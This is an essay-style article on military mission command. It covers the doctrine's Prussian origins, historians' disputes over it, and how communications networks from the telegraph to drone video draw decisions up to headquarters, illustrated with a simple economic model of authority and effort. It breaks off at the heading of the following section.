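# Mission command and the centralizing pull of communications networks

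## What mission command is and where it came from

Under mission command, a military commander states the purpose of a task and the result wanted, and lets the subordinate on the spot choose the method within set limits. English-speaking armies took the idea from Germany, where it is called Auftragstaktik, roughly "mission tactics". The alternative is detailed command, in which the commander specifies the method and subordinates refer decisions upward. Every army mixes the two, and officers have argued about the mixture since the mid-nineteenth century.

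A single task, written both ways, shows the difference. Suppose a battalion is to cross a river near a mill at seven in the morning. Its commander fears that enemy vehicles will come down the valley road on the far bank and strike the crossing from the side, and one company gets the job of preventing that. As a detailed order, the task might read:

> Leave the assembly area at 0500. Take the farm track to the stone bridge and cross at 0600. Occupy the north slope of Hill 210 by 0700, dig in facing the road, and await further orders.

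As a mission order it might read:

> The battalion crosses the river at the mill from 0700. Stop enemy vehicles from reaching the mill by the valley road until noon. Do not fire west of the church, where our own troops will be. My intent is to have the whole battalion on the far bank by noon, ready to push north, without a fight on its flank.

At ten to six the company reaches the stone bridge and finds that it has collapsed into the river. The captain knows the plan has failed, but can't tell from the detailed order whether the hill matters or only the road below it, whether eight o'clock would be soon enough, or whether the company may use another route. The only safe course is to call headquarters and wait. If the radio is dead, the captain has to wait anyway or guess.

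Under the mission order, the captain can work most of this out. The hill itself isn't the goal, so the company could ford the river lower down, cover the road from the near bank at a bend within missile range, or send one platoon across by boat and keep the rest back. The seven o'clock deadline still holds, and the captain knows why. The order still leaves gaps. Another unit may need the same ford, for example, which is a good reason to report the new plan as soon as the radio allows.

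### The terms, and the American manual

The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019), which soldiers usually call ADP 6-0, gives official definitions for most of the vocabulary. It defines mission command as the Army's approach to command and control that "empowers subordinate decision ..." Command and control, the older and broader term, means the exercise of authority over forces by a properly appointed commander, in whatever style.

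Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state. It is meant to let subordinates act toward that end without further orders when events depart from the plan. The Army wants commanders to write it personally, keep it to a brief paragraph, and make it plain enough that soldiers two levels down remember it. A mission order states what to achieve and why, but not how. The Army treats it as a technique for writing orders rather than a separate type of document, and it still specifies the task, the time, the resources and the minimum coordination that neighbouring units need.

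Disciplined initiative is action that a subordinate takes without new orders, within the commander's intent, when the situation changes. American doctrine makes this a duty, not just a permission. Subordinates follow the plan until they see that it no longer fits. If time permits, they then tell the commander what has changed and what they propose. If they cannot reach the commander, or the chance would pass while they tried, they must depart from the order. If they are unsure whether to call or act, the U.S. Army tells them to act, so long as they can stay within the intent. It also tells them to consider first whether the gain outweighs the risk of disrupting coordination with the rest of the operation, and whether the action serves the higher commander's purpose.

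German doctrine lets a subordinate abandon the assigned mission after a "fundamental change in the situation". The test, as Sonnenberger (2013) puts it in *Initiative within the Philosophy of Auftragstaktik*, is whether the commander would have given the same mission knowing how things would turn out. The captain's mission at the river passes this test, so it stands and only the route is lost. Sonnenberger, a German lieutenant colonel, also describes a more drastic kind of initiative, in which an officer acts outside the commander's intent, either to seize an opportunity the commander never imagined or to save a unit from pointless destruction. No manual codifies this, and he presents it as a logical extension of the doctrine.

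Detailed command has fewer advocates than mission command, and so fewer careful definitions. *Command in the Objective Force* (Wilbeck) notes that the American manual of 2003 presented the two as variations of command. The fullest description of detailed command is in *Auftragstaktik* (1987) by Nelsen, then a major, who wanted the Army to give it up. Nelsen describes a centralized style in which the senior commander gathers masses of information, makes all key decisions precisely, turns them into a detailed plan and supervises its execution closely. In this style, a wrong decision is considered worse than none, and overwhelming force makes up for slow reactions. The description omits the style's main use, which is coordinating many units whose actions depend on each other and must happen at the right minute.

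The U.S. Army's seven principles of mission command are competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. A commander can write only the intent and the orders on the day. The other five are habits and states of the force, and the right degree of control depends heavily on them. The Army tells commanders to judge that degree afresh in each situation, based on the enemy, the terrain, the time available, the legal and ethical ambiguity of the task, and the unit's training and cohesion. Breaching an obstacle, landing troops by helicopter and crossing a river call for tighter control because many units must act together in a short time. A pursuit calls for less. The degree of control can also change within one operation. The flight and landing of a helicopter assault need exact timing, but the fight on the ground afterwards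 does not. In the example above, the commander might reasonably control the crossing at the mill minute by minute and still leave the flank company to act on its own.

The July 2019 edition of ADP 6-0 appears to be the latest, but the doctrine around it has changed. The 2019 text ties mission command to "unified land operations", which was then the Army's operating concept. In 2022 the Army replaced that concept with multidomain operations, which combines effects on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace, according to the U.S. Army's *How the Army Fights* (2026). The U.S. Army's *New and updated field manuals aid commanders, staffs* reports that the Army also updated its companion manuals on planning and staff work at about that time. The basic definitions of mission command seem not to have changed.

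### How Prussia came to it

On 14 October 1806 Napoleon beat the Prussian army at Jena. (The American manual misdates the battle to 1809.) Sonnenberger quotes an account by the historian Robert Citino that emphasizes French initiative. Marshal Lannes had seized a bridgehead the night before on his own judgment, and Marshal Ney pushed into the line without orders. Prussian infantry, meanwhile, halted and formed up as if on parade, within range of French skirmishers.

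The contrast came from the size of the armies. Frederick the Great never led more than about 60,000 men in a single battle, and could hope to direct them from a hill. The armies of the Napoleonic period were too big for that. They had to spread out to find enough roads and food, and a general could not closely direct corps he could not see. The Prussian reformers Gerhard von Scharnhorst and August von Gneisenau responded with a trained general staff and an educated officer corps.

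Progress after that was uneven. The 1812 infantry regulations already recognised that a skirmisher is mostly on his own and needs judgment. The 1847 regulations were nearly twice as long and went back to more mechanical drill.

New technology and the army's own leadership then pushed it the other way. The breech-loading rifle made dense formations suicidal, so units had to scatter on the battlefield as well as on the march. *A Game of Contexts* (Schuurman, 2019) adds the railway, and treats mission tactics as a product of the technological revolution in firearms and rail transport. Helmuth von Moltke became chief of the general staff in 1857. Watching the staff's war games the next year, he was appalled at the quantity of paper and ruled that an order should contain only what subordinates cannot determine for themselves. The historian Jörg Muth, in *The Language of Mission Command and the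 Necessity of an Historical Approach* (The Strategy Bridge), still considers this the best definition of mission command available.

That December the Prince Regent issued a Cabinet Order attacking "premature intervention by superiors", which in his view killed the joy of service and prevented officers from learning independence. Intervention here means that a higher commander takes or overrules a decision that had been left to a subordinate. Moltke objected to it on practical grounds. He thought its advantage was "largely illusory", because the general takes over other people's work, ruins their effectiveness, and takes on more tasks than he can do. The *Instructions for Large Unit Commanders* of 1869, which Moltke edited closely, therefore state that the higher the headquarters, the shorter and more general its orders should be.

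The founding stories of mission command, good and bad, come from the wars of 1864 to 1871. On the evening of 2 July 1866, Prussian patrols found the Austrian army near Königgrätz, and messengers rode through the night. General von Bonin, commanding I Corps, had permission to advance before his direct superior's orders arrived, but he waited for them. He received them between 7:15 and 7:45 in the morning and did not get his vanguard moving until 9:30. It reached the battle at 4:30 in the afternoon. General von Alvensleben of the Guards marched toward the sound of the guns without waiting for orders and brought relief around noon, when the Prussians in the Swiepwald forest were close to defeat. The king gave him Prussia's highest decoration for bravery.

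Four years later, General von Steinmetz's initiative wrecked the plan to encircle the French just behind their border. His First Army was to swing round and hit them in the flank while Second Army held them in front. Instead he attacked them head-on at Spicheren and blocked the roads reserved for Second Army. Moltke had to resort to direct orders to coordinate the armies again. The general staff's published study of the episode nonetheless passes no judgment on Steinmetz, and the same series praises Prince Friedrich Karl for a failed attack at Missunde in 1864. Sonnenberger reads this as policy, since the editors wanted officers to act without fear of hindsight. That reading is persuasive, and it also means that the Prussian case histories are poor evidence of how often initiative succeeded, because their editors chose them to teach officers the habit of taking it.

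At first, captains and lieutenants had to make decisions that had belonged to their seniors. Because nobody had trained them for this, the results were, in Nelsen's judgment, "frequently disastrous". The army responded with the drill regulations of 1888, under which a battalion commander gave each company a mission and let its captain choose the method. The commander overrode him only for an obvious misunderstanding or a mistake that could take the battle in the wrong direction. In the foreword, Wilhelm II threatened officers who narrowed this freedom with forced retirement. The regulations of 1906 went further. If events had overtaken an order, the subordinate was obliged not to carry it out as written, and he took full responsibility for that choice. The regulations treated failing to act as a worse fault than choosing the wrong action.

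### What historians dispute

Almost everything in this history beyond the regulations themselves is open to argument, including the origin of the word "Auftragstaktik". Nelsen held that it came into general use only after the Second World War, when former German generals coined it to describe how their army had fought. Sonnenberger finds the term from 1906. The historian David Stahel, in *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)*, places its first appearance in German military publications in the 1890s, alongside rivals such as *Auftragsverfahren* ("task system"). Stahel relies on Stephan Leistenschneider's work, the first properly scholarly study of the concept's origins, and the 1890s date looks the safest. Nobody seems able to name a single inventor. The generals did not coin the term, given these earlier uses, but Nelsen could still be right that it came into general use only after the war.

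Historians disagree more about how old the practice is. Muth traces it to the seventeenth century, by way of Frederick the Great, and says Moltke only put it into words. Citino also sees one unbroken tradition. Leistenschneider, as Stahel reports, found instead that it was a radical idea that began with the royal reforms of 1858, owed only its starting point to Scharnhorst, and met stiff resistance. The American manual follows the account of a longer tradition, but it lists Moltke among the reformers who responded to Jena, though he was a small child when Napoleon won there.

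The resistance, led by "normal-tacticians" such as the generals Wilhelm von Scherff and Albert von Boguslawski, deserves more respect than it usually gets. They did not dislike initiative as such, but they thought an infantry attack under modern fire was so complicated that troops could manage it only through uniform, drilled forms. They feared that officers free to improvise would weaken discipline and scatter the mass and firepower on which success depended. They lost the argument over the 1888 regulations, but the debate continued until German observers had studied the Boer War and the Russo-Japanese War.

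Muth is enthusiastic about how consistently German armies practised their published doctrine. He cites American intelligence reports from the Second World War. In one, a regiment with heavy artillery and air support needed three days to take a position from an understrength battalion. Its commander was a 22-year-old lieutenant who had been in charge for two days because all his superiors were dead. But an anecdote about one lieutenant cannot show how an army of millions normally worked.

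The historian Marco Sigg studied the practice more systematically, from the wars of unification to 1945, and examined three German divisions of the Second World War in detail. According to Stahel, Sigg found little Auftragstaktik at the lower tactical levels, where radio and the custom of leading from the front let superiors direct their juniors closely. One 1944 training document put deviation from orders at 5 percent and adherence at 95. Sigg found too much Auftragstaktik among senior commanders, who went well beyond their orders, and sometimes against them, out of ambition, rivalry and a tendency to overestimate what an attack could achieve. His divisions were mostly fighting defensively on the Eastern Front in 1942 and 1943, so the finding about junior officers may not apply to the mobile campaigns.

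German commanders also limited initiative during those campaigns. In May 1940 their columns had to move through the Ardennes along narrow roads on a strict timetable, and some officers ignored their assigned routes. On the second day General von Kleist blamed the resulting jams on independent decisions by lower-level leaders and, according to the U.S. Army's account, threatened offenders with death if things got worse. A few days later, when the same troops were fighting to cross the Meuse, their superiors expected constant initiative from them. Stahel concludes that there was never a golden age of mission command, and on this evidence he seems to be right. The German army strongly preferred delegation but applied it unevenly, and its commanders suspended it when roads or timing required.

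### How other armies took it up

American officers began studying the Prussian army almost as soon as it had beaten France. General Sherman toured Europe in 1871 and 1872, and in the 1890s Eben Swift, an instructor at Fort Leavenworth, adapted German methods of writing orders and illustrated them with examples from the American Civil War. Patterson's *Commander's Intent* (1995) traces the history from there to the Army's first formal doctrine, the Field Service Regulations of 1905, which gave the standard order a paragraph headed "Intentions of the Commanding Officer". The regulations also warned against detailed instructions wherever an order would take long to arrive, and advised commanders to stress the object and leave the means open.

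After 1945 the Army largely lost the concept. It returned with the 1982 edition of the manual *Operations*, which people commonly treat as the start of mission-type command in the United States. Patterson shows that the link to 1905 was broken by then. Lieutenant Colonel Huba Wass de Czege, who led the drafting, took his definition of intent from the German doctrine of the day and had not read Swift. The published 1982 manual mentions intent only in a passage on mission orders. A full definition, nearly identical to his draft, followed in 1986. The British Army adopted mission command in the same decade, and its leading advocate was General Sir Nigel Bagnall, who became the army's professional head in 1985.

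The U.S. Army then spent two decades changing its labels for command and control. Its *Mission Command* (2003) carried the subtitle "Command and Control of Army Forces" and made mission command the Army's preferred way of exercising command and control. In October 2010 TRADOC, the Army's training and doctrine headquarters, published the *U.S. Army Functional Concept for Mission Command, 2016-2028* (2010). It replaced "command and control" with "mission command" as the name of a warfighting function, one of the broad groups of tasks into which the Army divides its work. The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2012) dropped the subtitle. By then "mission command" could mean a philosophy of delegation, a staff function, or the computers and radios in a headquarters.

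The Army came to regret this. For seven years, under the official terminology, a commander who bought a better network for watching subordinates was improving mission command. *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine* (Stenson and Crisco, 2019) describes the confusion that followed the change and the remedy. The 2019 edition brought back "command and control" for the function and the equipment, kept "mission command" for the approach alone, and restored the 2003 subtitle. The reversal was partial, since the Army never withdrew its commitment to delegation.

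### The argument from local knowledge and delay

The Prussians arrived at the short argument for mission command through experience, and the U.S. Army now states it more or less outright.

The argument for mission command starts with the difference between what officers on the spot know and what headquarters knows. An officer at a broken bridge can see the bridge, the current, the state of the company and perhaps the enemy, while headquarters has a map and yesterday's reports. Even if all the information reached headquarters, no commander could absorb it all or make every decision a battle requires.

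Delay is another problem for a distant commander. A report has to travel up, someone has to understand it and choose, and an order has to travel back. If this takes longer than the opportunity lasts, even a good order arrives too late. Before Königgrätz, the first messenger left at half past nine in the evening, and the aide carrying the king's decision reached army headquarters at four in the morning. That was fast enough for planning the next day's battle, but too slow for responding to events during it.

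Headquarters usually can't avoid the delay by deciding everything beforehand, because plans mostly don't hold. Moltke thought that no plan reaches with any certainty beyond the first meeting with the enemy's main force, because the enemy also makes choices and each clash creates a situation that nobody planned for. An order that fixes the method therefore depends on the situation staying as the writer imagined it.

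So the person on the spot, who has the knowledge, should have the authority to decide. But that person knows little about the rest of the battle, so headquarters communicates its intent, explaining the one thing it does know better, which is what the whole operation is for.

The reasoning is good, but enthusiasts sometimes take too much from it. It supports delegating the method but not the purpose. It also weakens as one unit's action comes to depend on another's, because knowledge of the neighbours then matters more than knowledge of the ground. Steinmetz could see the French in front of him but disregarded Second Army's roads. Two of the premises, about who sees most and how slowly messages move, depend on communications, and German officers between the world wars were already saying that radio had changed both. The premises about overload and about plans failing do not depend on message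 speed in the same way.

### The conditions it needs

Subordinates need to be competent before commanders delegate to them, because delegating to someone who cannot do the job is neglect. Prussian lieutenants in 1866 and 1870 had the freedom before they had the training. The U.S. Army therefore tells commanders to give more direction until they are satisfied that a subordinate understands the task, and less as confidence grows.

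The commander must trust the subordinate to use freedom for the common purpose, and the subordinate must trust the commander to stand by an honest decision that turns out badly. In April 1864 General Grant wrote to Sherman that he would not lay down a plan of campaign, only the work to be done, and left him "free to execute it in your own way". Grant also asked to see Sherman's plan as early as possible. Sherman replied within the week, explaining what he meant to do and how it served the common design. Soldiers now call such an account a backbrief. Before acting, the subordinate tells the commander how he or she understands the task and plans to carry it out. This lets the commander catch a misunderstanding without dictating the method. Experimenters have found reason to doubt that readers always understand a commander's intent as its author meant it.

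Shared training makes short orders possible, and an army that copies their form without that training gets vague orders. In Nelsen's account, German officers spent long hours with their seniors studying maps and sand tables and walking the ground, learning how each other thought. They also used terms in the same sense. A subordinate could then infer what an intent left unstated, and a commander could guess what the subordinate would do with it.

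Tolerance of error is probably the hardest condition for a peacetime institution to meet. German instructors had no approved solutions to tactical problems. They asked students to explain their reasoning and avoided humiliating them in public. The U.S. Army seemed less tolerant when Nelsen wrote. In 1984 it surveyed 23,000 of its officers, and 49 percent of those who answered thought that a bold, original and creative officer could not survive in it. Nelsen attributed over-control to commanders' fear that a subordinate's mistake would damage their own careers. In an April 2019 article cited by War Room, the Army War College's online journal, General Stephen Townsend and two fellow officers still described garrison bureaucracy as often at odds with mission command.

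War wears these conditions down. Five weeks into the invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941, the 20th Panzer Division reported that its infantry brigades had lost half their officers. Stahel links this rate partly to the habit of pushing responsibility, and therefore officers, forward. The First World War had also worn these conditions down. As trained leaders died and hastily prepared reservists replaced them, German commanders on the Western Front wrote longer and more detailed orders, until new defensive and assault tactics forced the army to train for initiative again.

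## The view that networks pull decisions up to headquarters

Prussian generals delegated partly because distance and slow messages left them no choice. Many officers and scholars think delegation weakens whenever a new device lets headquarters see farther and communicate faster, whatever the army's doctrine.

The military historian Martin van Creveld made this case in *Command in war* (1985), which studies campaigns from Jena to Vietnam. He treated command as a struggle with uncertainty. *Tyranny of the Immediate* (McMullen, 2020), by a major at the Canadian Forces College, sets out the choice that van Creveld thought a headquarters faces. It can gather more information until the people at the top know enough to decide, or it can leave decisions to the units that already have the best information and accept that it will know less itself. A better network seems to let senior commanders delegate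 without knowing less, but van Creveld thought this was mostly an illusion. The telegraph, the radio and the helicopter each gave commanders new possibilities but also new limitations.

The political scientist Peter W. Singer (2009) gave the view its best-known phrase in *Tactical Generals*. A tactical general is a senior officer who uses modern communications links to make decisions that belong several ranks below. Singer meant the term as the inverse of the "strategic corporal", a Marine general's name for the junior soldier whose actions can now affect a whole war. Serving officers have written similar complaints. Defense One (2017) reported that General Mark Milley, the U.S. Army's chief of staff, had sharply criticized Army leaders for using information technology to micromanage troops.

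### From the telegraph to live video

In January 1778 the American commissioners in Paris ordered Captain John Paul Jones to use his ship to distress the enemy in whatever way he judged best. Two Marine officers, Friedman and Garard (2020), quote the order in *Technology-Enabled Mission Command* as an example of the trust that governments once had to place in distant commanders. A message from Britain to America then took eight weeks (Snodgrass 2012, *From Fog to Friction*), so nobody in Europe could direct a captain closely.

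During the Crimean War of 1853 to 1856, the telegraph gave governments a much faster link to their commanders in the field. When the war began, London waited weeks for news. Peterson records in *The Queen's Messenger* that the first detailed newspaper account of the battle of Balaklava took twenty days to appear. In December 1854 the British government accepted a private company's offer to lay some 300 nautical miles of telegraph cable under the Black Sea, from Varna to Balaklava. The cable had been laid by 26 April 1855, although Hansard records the First Lord of the Admiralty telling the Commons that day that a stretch near Varna still had no wire. London and Paris could soon reach their commanders within about a day, according to History Hit's *How Crimea Became the First "People's War"*.

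The commanders did not welcome the telegraph. Lord Raglan had been cool even to an earlier plan for sending brief summaries through the nearest telegraph office. He gave no reason, but Peterson guesses that he feared for his independence. His successor, General Simpson, supposedly complained that "the confounded telegraph has ruined everything", a line from Tom Standage's history of the telegraph that the blog Slightly Intrepid (2013) reproduces. The French commander, Pélissier, made similar complaints and had to listen to advice from Napoleon III by telegraph, according to TheArticle's *How telegraphy reshaped international politics*. Singer describes generals sipping tea in England while they sent daily plans to the front, which goes well beyond the trivial questions and unwanted advice that Simpson and Pélissier complained of.

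Prussian generals also complained about the telegraph. Burke (2016), in *We Preach Subordinate Empowerment, So Why Don't We Practice It?*, quotes one of them on the misery of a "telegraph wire attached to his back", a phrase that writers usually credit to Moltke. But the telegraph of Moltke's time mostly connected a capital or a supreme headquarters to the commander of an army. It did not reach battalions, and the orders for Königgrätz still travelled on horseback. The telegraph cases therefore provide evidence about the top of the chain of command but little about captains.

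During the Second World War, Burke writes, many American company commanders went out on patrol with their platoons just to get away from their superiors' demands on the radio. Radio also helped superiors direct their juniors closely in the German divisions that Sigg studied. Singer adds that Hitler sent detailed orders to individual units on the Eastern Front, and that during the American attempt to rescue the cargo ship *Mayaguez* in 1975, Washington sent the commander on the scene so much advice that he eventually turned his radios off.

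A commander with only a radio depends on what others choose to report, but in Vietnam the helicopter let him see for himself. Van Creveld popularized the image of a company in a firefight with its battalion commander circling overhead, the brigade commander above him, and sometimes the division commander higher still, each wanting the captain to explain over the radio what was going on. Bolton (2017), in *Overkill*, calls the habit of directing patrols from a thousand feet up "loathsome" and thinks that Army officers with digital maps now do much the same. It is unclear how often all three commanders circled over a single company.

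By the time of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, a superior no longer had to be in the same country as the troops he was directing. Breaking Defense (2017) describes how a satellite tracking system called Blue Force Tracker showed each unit's position on its commander's screen, while drones filmed from above and radios kept everyone in contact. One drone supported the U.S. Army's V Corps when it entered Iraq in 2003, and a few years later, by Singer's figures, about 700 did. General Tommy Franks recalls in his memoir, which Snodgrass cites, that he spent hours at his headquarters in Tampa, Florida, watching drone video of insurgents in a vehicle in Afghanistan, then personally arranged for two Navy jets to bomb it. An unnamed four-star general proudly told Singer that he had watched a compound for two hours, ordered the strike and chosen the size of the bomb. During one battle in Iraq, four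 generals told a battalion commander where to put his units. A brigadier general watching on video in Baghdad told a special forces captain, who was hunting an escaped insurgent, where to place individual soldiers.

There are fewer of these vivid stories than there seem to be, because articles repeat them. Snodgrass takes the battalion commander and the captain from Singer, and Burke links to Singer for the claim that leaders position individual troops from thousands of miles away, so counting articles would count the same incidents several times. Many of Singer's witnesses are anonymous, which makes their accounts hard to check. *The Rise of the Tactical General*, a shorter piece by Singer for Brookings, gives the believable reason that people in the service fear for their careers if they talk about it. Also, nobody tells stories about the general who watched the video and kept quiet. The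 stories can therefore show that such meddling happens and how it works, but surveys and comparisons are needed to establish how common it is.

### Why headquarters step in

People who hold this view tend to use "micromanagement" to describe several mechanisms. Distinguishing the mechanisms is useful because they have different remedies.

The simplest reason is that networks make it easier to watch subordinates. A colonel who wanted to know what a company was doing once had to ask for a report, which took up the captain's time, or drive out and look. McMullen, drawing on Thomas Sowers's doctoral research on American and British officers in Iraq, points out that a tracker sends its position automatically, so watching takes almost no effort once the system exists. One American officer in Iraq had soldiers at a checkpoint close to a unit that had just come under attack and was asking for help.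 As soon as they began to move, a headquarters three levels up called to ask why and ordered them to stay where they were. Without the tracker, that headquarters would probably have learned of the move only after it was over.

During the Kosovo operations of 1999, drone video became such a distraction in the Pentagon that officials shut it off everywhere except the watch floor, according to an officer whom Snodgrass interviewed. Anyone who needed the video could still get it with a little effort. If that effort was enough to keep people away, many of them must have been watching only because it was easy.

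When superiors can easily watch an operation, they can also be blamed for more of what goes wrong. A general with a live feed of a failed operation cannot say, as one without a link could, that he had no way of knowing what was happening, even if he was looking at something else. In Kosovo, General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, bypassed two subordinate commanders and matched weapons to targets himself. He later wrote that he had gone further into the details than he would have liked because he expected to answer for the result. Singer's four-star general reasoned the same way about civilian deaths. The writer Bing West told Snodgrass that "risk aversion leads to intervention, and information technology enables it."

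This is a reasonable calculation for the general, so lectures about trust are unlikely to change it. Switching off the screen doesn't fully solve the problem either, since people can ask afterwards why it was off. According to a U.S. Army summary of a 2025 thesis by Major Salvatore Corrado, when a junior commander departs slightly from what seniors expected, those watching the data feel compelled to step in, and each intervention erodes trust on both sides. Fear of blame also lengthens orders. McMullen notes that digital messages leave a permanent record, so a staff sends subordinates everything it has in case someone later asks why it held a document back. British planners in Iraq in 2003 regularly issued orders of more than 100 pages, which were often out of date before they went out.

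Headquarters can also reduce a subordinate's freedom by asking questions, even when it overrules nothing. The military theorist Jim Storr, whom McMullen quotes, holds that the amount of information grows with the square of the number of people involved, while the capacity to process it grows only in proportion to their number. If every officer on a staff may need to talk to every other, ten people make 45 pairs and twenty make 190, so doubling the staff roughly quadruples the possible conversations. American and British tactical headquarters in the 2003 war were more than 25 percent larger than in 1991, largely to handle the information the new systems produced, and the larger staffs then asked for more.

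Subordinates have to spend time answering headquarters' requests for information. Small American units in Iraq had to submit daily PowerPoint "storyboards" of their patrols, often with only one or two computers to make them on. The American ground commander in Operation Anaconda, a 2002 battle in Afghanistan, complained in an account that Singer cites that staff officers in the United States telephoned the headquarters running the fight for details to put in their own generals' morning briefings. Bolton saw a similar problem in peacetime at a training centre in Louisiana. His unit planned on paper and sent its orders through a simple vehicle terminal, but the headquarters above wanted everything again in a digital briefing system, which tied up the brigade's commander and two of his most senior officers for long periods. Bolton admits that the unit had little practice with the system, but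 the second version was still extra work that served only the headquarters above.

A general who spends two hours choosing a bomb is doing a junior officer's job instead of work that no junior officer can do. Singer suspects that generals are drawn to such tasks because most of them remember their years in the field as the best of their careers.

Subordinates learn to wait for instructions. Sir Horace Rumbold, a British ambassador in Vienna, noticed this in diplomats long before there were drones. He deplored the "telegraphic demoralisation" of people who had once acted for themselves and were now, as TheArticle quotes him, "content to be at the end of the wire". American officers call this habit "Mother, may I?", and it can develop without any order. McMullen attributes it to subordinates knowing they are being watched, and Burke to convenience, since a lieutenant with a text terminal in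 the vehicle can ask for guidance at any moment and so does. An Air Force officer told Singer that information that could have saved lives sat in someone's e-mail queue for six hours.

The most lasting effect may be that junior officers don't learn to decide for themselves. A Marine officer in Afghanistan received incompatible orders from three senior commanders. One wanted him to seize a town 50 miles away, another only the road outside it, and the third told him to go no further than five miles from his base. He was a veteran of the 1991 Gulf War, confident enough to risk his career on his own judgment, and he took the town. In another of Singer's interviews, a former drone squadron commander worried about lieutenants who grow up believing that the people at the screens know better. Those lieutenants will one day hold the senior posts without ever having made a decision like the Marine's.

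Finally, a live picture seems to show more than it does. During Anaconda, the division's fire-support coordinator, Major Louis Bello, found that commanders watching video tended to concentrate on what was in the frame, when something outside it was often more important. Commanders also saw what they expected in the same battle, when they watched al-Qaeda fighters cross a mountain on live video and mistook them for Americans because their plan had Americans there.

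Maps mislead in a similar way. Early in the 2003 invasion, General Franks saw no Iraqi units near several V Corps units on the tracking display, concluded that the V Corps units were idle, and berated the commander of his land forces. In the account Singer retells, those units were in one of the hardest fights of the invasion, against bands of irregulars too small to have their own symbols on the map. Bolton adds that the symbols for friendly forces generally mark vehicles, so a wood full of soldiers on foot can look empty. Better information can also slow a commander down, because the next report might always be the decisive one. The historians John Ferris and Michael Handel named this the Schwarzkopf syndrome, after the American commander in the 1991 Gulf War.

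Overconfidence makes the other mechanisms more harmful. A general who steps in because it's easy, or because he fears blame, may still improve the decision if he knows more than the captain, but if he only thinks he does, he replaces a better decision with a worse one.

Most of these writers stop short of saying that technology must centralize decisions. Burke comes close, claiming that every improvement in information technology leads to more central control. That is too strong for the evidence, because German commanders in 1940 had radios and still expected constant initiative at the Meuse. Friedman and Garard partly blame rigid management habits that the American forces took from industry in the early twentieth century, and a personnel system that moves officers before they have learned to trust each other. They argue that information technology strengthens whatever habits an organization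 already has, and that prudent use of it could support delegation. The foreword to McGrath's U.S. Army history of battle command likewise attributes success mainly to how technology and the commander's personal technique work together.

### A model of watching and effort

Subordinates may stop using their judgment for purely practical reasons, even if nobody is timid, resentful or badly trained. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) presents an economic model in which this happens. Aghion and Tirole had firms in mind, and their examples include boards, managers and thesis advisers.

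They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, actual control over the decision. A superior who has the right to decide but knows little does best to approve whatever a well-informed subordinate suggests, because choosing blindly could be disastrous. The subordinate then has real authority. If the superior learns enough to judge the matter, she decides for herself, and real authority moves up to her without any change in the rules. Critics of digital command say that networks have moved real authority upward in this way in armies whose doctrine still calls for delegation.

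In a simple version of the model, a superior and a subordinate each try to find out which of several courses of action is a good one. The superior succeeds with probability *E*. The subordinate chooses his effort *e*, which is also his probability of succeeding. Effort reduces his payoff by *e*²/2, so each equal increase in his chance of success reduces it by more than the last. He gains 1 if he gets to carry out the course he prefers.

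If the superior is informed, she decides, and it makes no difference whether he had worked the problem out. His effort matters only in the remaining 1 − *E* of cases. The part of his payoff that depends on effort is therefore

(1 − *E*)*e* − *e*²/2.

The subordinate gains 1 − *E* from a little more effort and loses *e*. He increases his effort until the two are equal, so *e* = 1 − *E*. He therefore puts less effort into finding things out when his superior knows more.

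The chance that at least one of them is informed is 1 minus the chance that both are ignorant, or 1 − (1 − *E*)(1 − *e*). Since *e* = 1 − *E*, this equals 1 − *E*(1 − *E*).

| Superior informed, and decides (*E*) | Subordinate informed (*e*) | Subordinate decides | At least one informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.84 |

Suppose a new network raises the superior's chance of being informed from 0.2 to 0.5. The chance that anyone knows what to do drops from 0.84 to 0.75, because the subordinate cuts his effort by more than her better information makes up for. If her chance rises to 0.8, the organization is back at 0.84, but nearly all the decisions are now made at the top. The organization therefore does worst when headquarters is only partly informed. That gives the critics some support, but it also helps anyone who thinks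 sensors will soon make headquarters very well informed. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a superior who is already very well informed should keep the decision.

The two arrangements in the table that score 0.84 are not equally safe, however. If an enemy jams the link, so that the superior knows nothing, and the subordinate has had no time to change his habits, a lightly watched subordinate still knows what to do with probability 0.8. For a closely watched one, the probability is 0.2. In Ukraine, constant radio traffic also helps the enemy find command posts, as CEPA points out, so a force may have to cut its own link.

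The example also assumes that a superior who thinks she is informed is right, which the stories about Anaconda and the tracking map put in doubt. Suppose she is wrong one time in five and overrules the subordinate anyway. The chance that whoever decides knows what to do becomes 0.80 in the first row, 0.65 in the second and 0.68 in the third, which breaks the tie in favour of light watching. The one-in-five figure is invented and is not an estimate for real headquarters.

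Much also depends on whether the two people want the same thing. The table counts a decision by an informed subordinate as no worse than one by an informed superior. If she gets only half as much value from his preferred choice as from her own, her expected value, before subtracting her own effort, is 0.52 in the first row, about 0.63 in the second and 0.82 in the third. More knowledge at the top then always helps her, even though it still discourages him. In this model, watching a subordinate can do harm when he and his commander trust each other, as mission command requires.

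The model is also limited to initiative, meaning the search for a good course of action that nobody knows beforehand. Aghion and Tirole contrast this with ordinary monitoring, where everyone already knows what misconduct looks like, as with embezzlement or tax evasion, and closer watching makes people behave better. A sergeant who checks whether sentries are awake is doing ordinary monitoring and won't harm their initiative, but watching a captain look for a ford could discourage the search.

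The paper also describes conditions that protect initiative when the superior keeps the right to decide. A superior overloaded with subordinates can't look closely into what each is doing, and urgency leaves her little time to investigate. Networks weaken both of these protections, at least when the enemy gives headquarters time to look. A superior's reputation for stepping in only on important matters also protects initiative. Having several superiors can also protect a subordinate if all of them must agree before overruling him. The officer in Afghanistan with three sets of orders lacked that protection because each of his superiors could intervene alone.

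Some of the example's assumptions only simplify the arithmetic. It treats *E* as fixed, whereas in the full model the superior chooses how hard to look, and she looks less when she expects the subordinate to be well informed. The cost *e*²/2 lets a completely unwatched subordinate reach certainty, which the paper rules out by making the marginal cost rise without limit as the subordinate approaches it. The example also assumes that each person is either fully informed or knows nothing, and that there is only one decision.

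The example cannot show how large the effect is in war, because it leaves out the enemy, the delay between seeing and ordering, and the need to coordinate with neighbouring units. It also assumes that the subordinate's only reason to learn is the chance to decide. A captain under fire has to understand the ground to keep the company alive, whoever gives the orders, so his effort would probably fall by much less than it does in the table.

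## The view that networks can push decisions down

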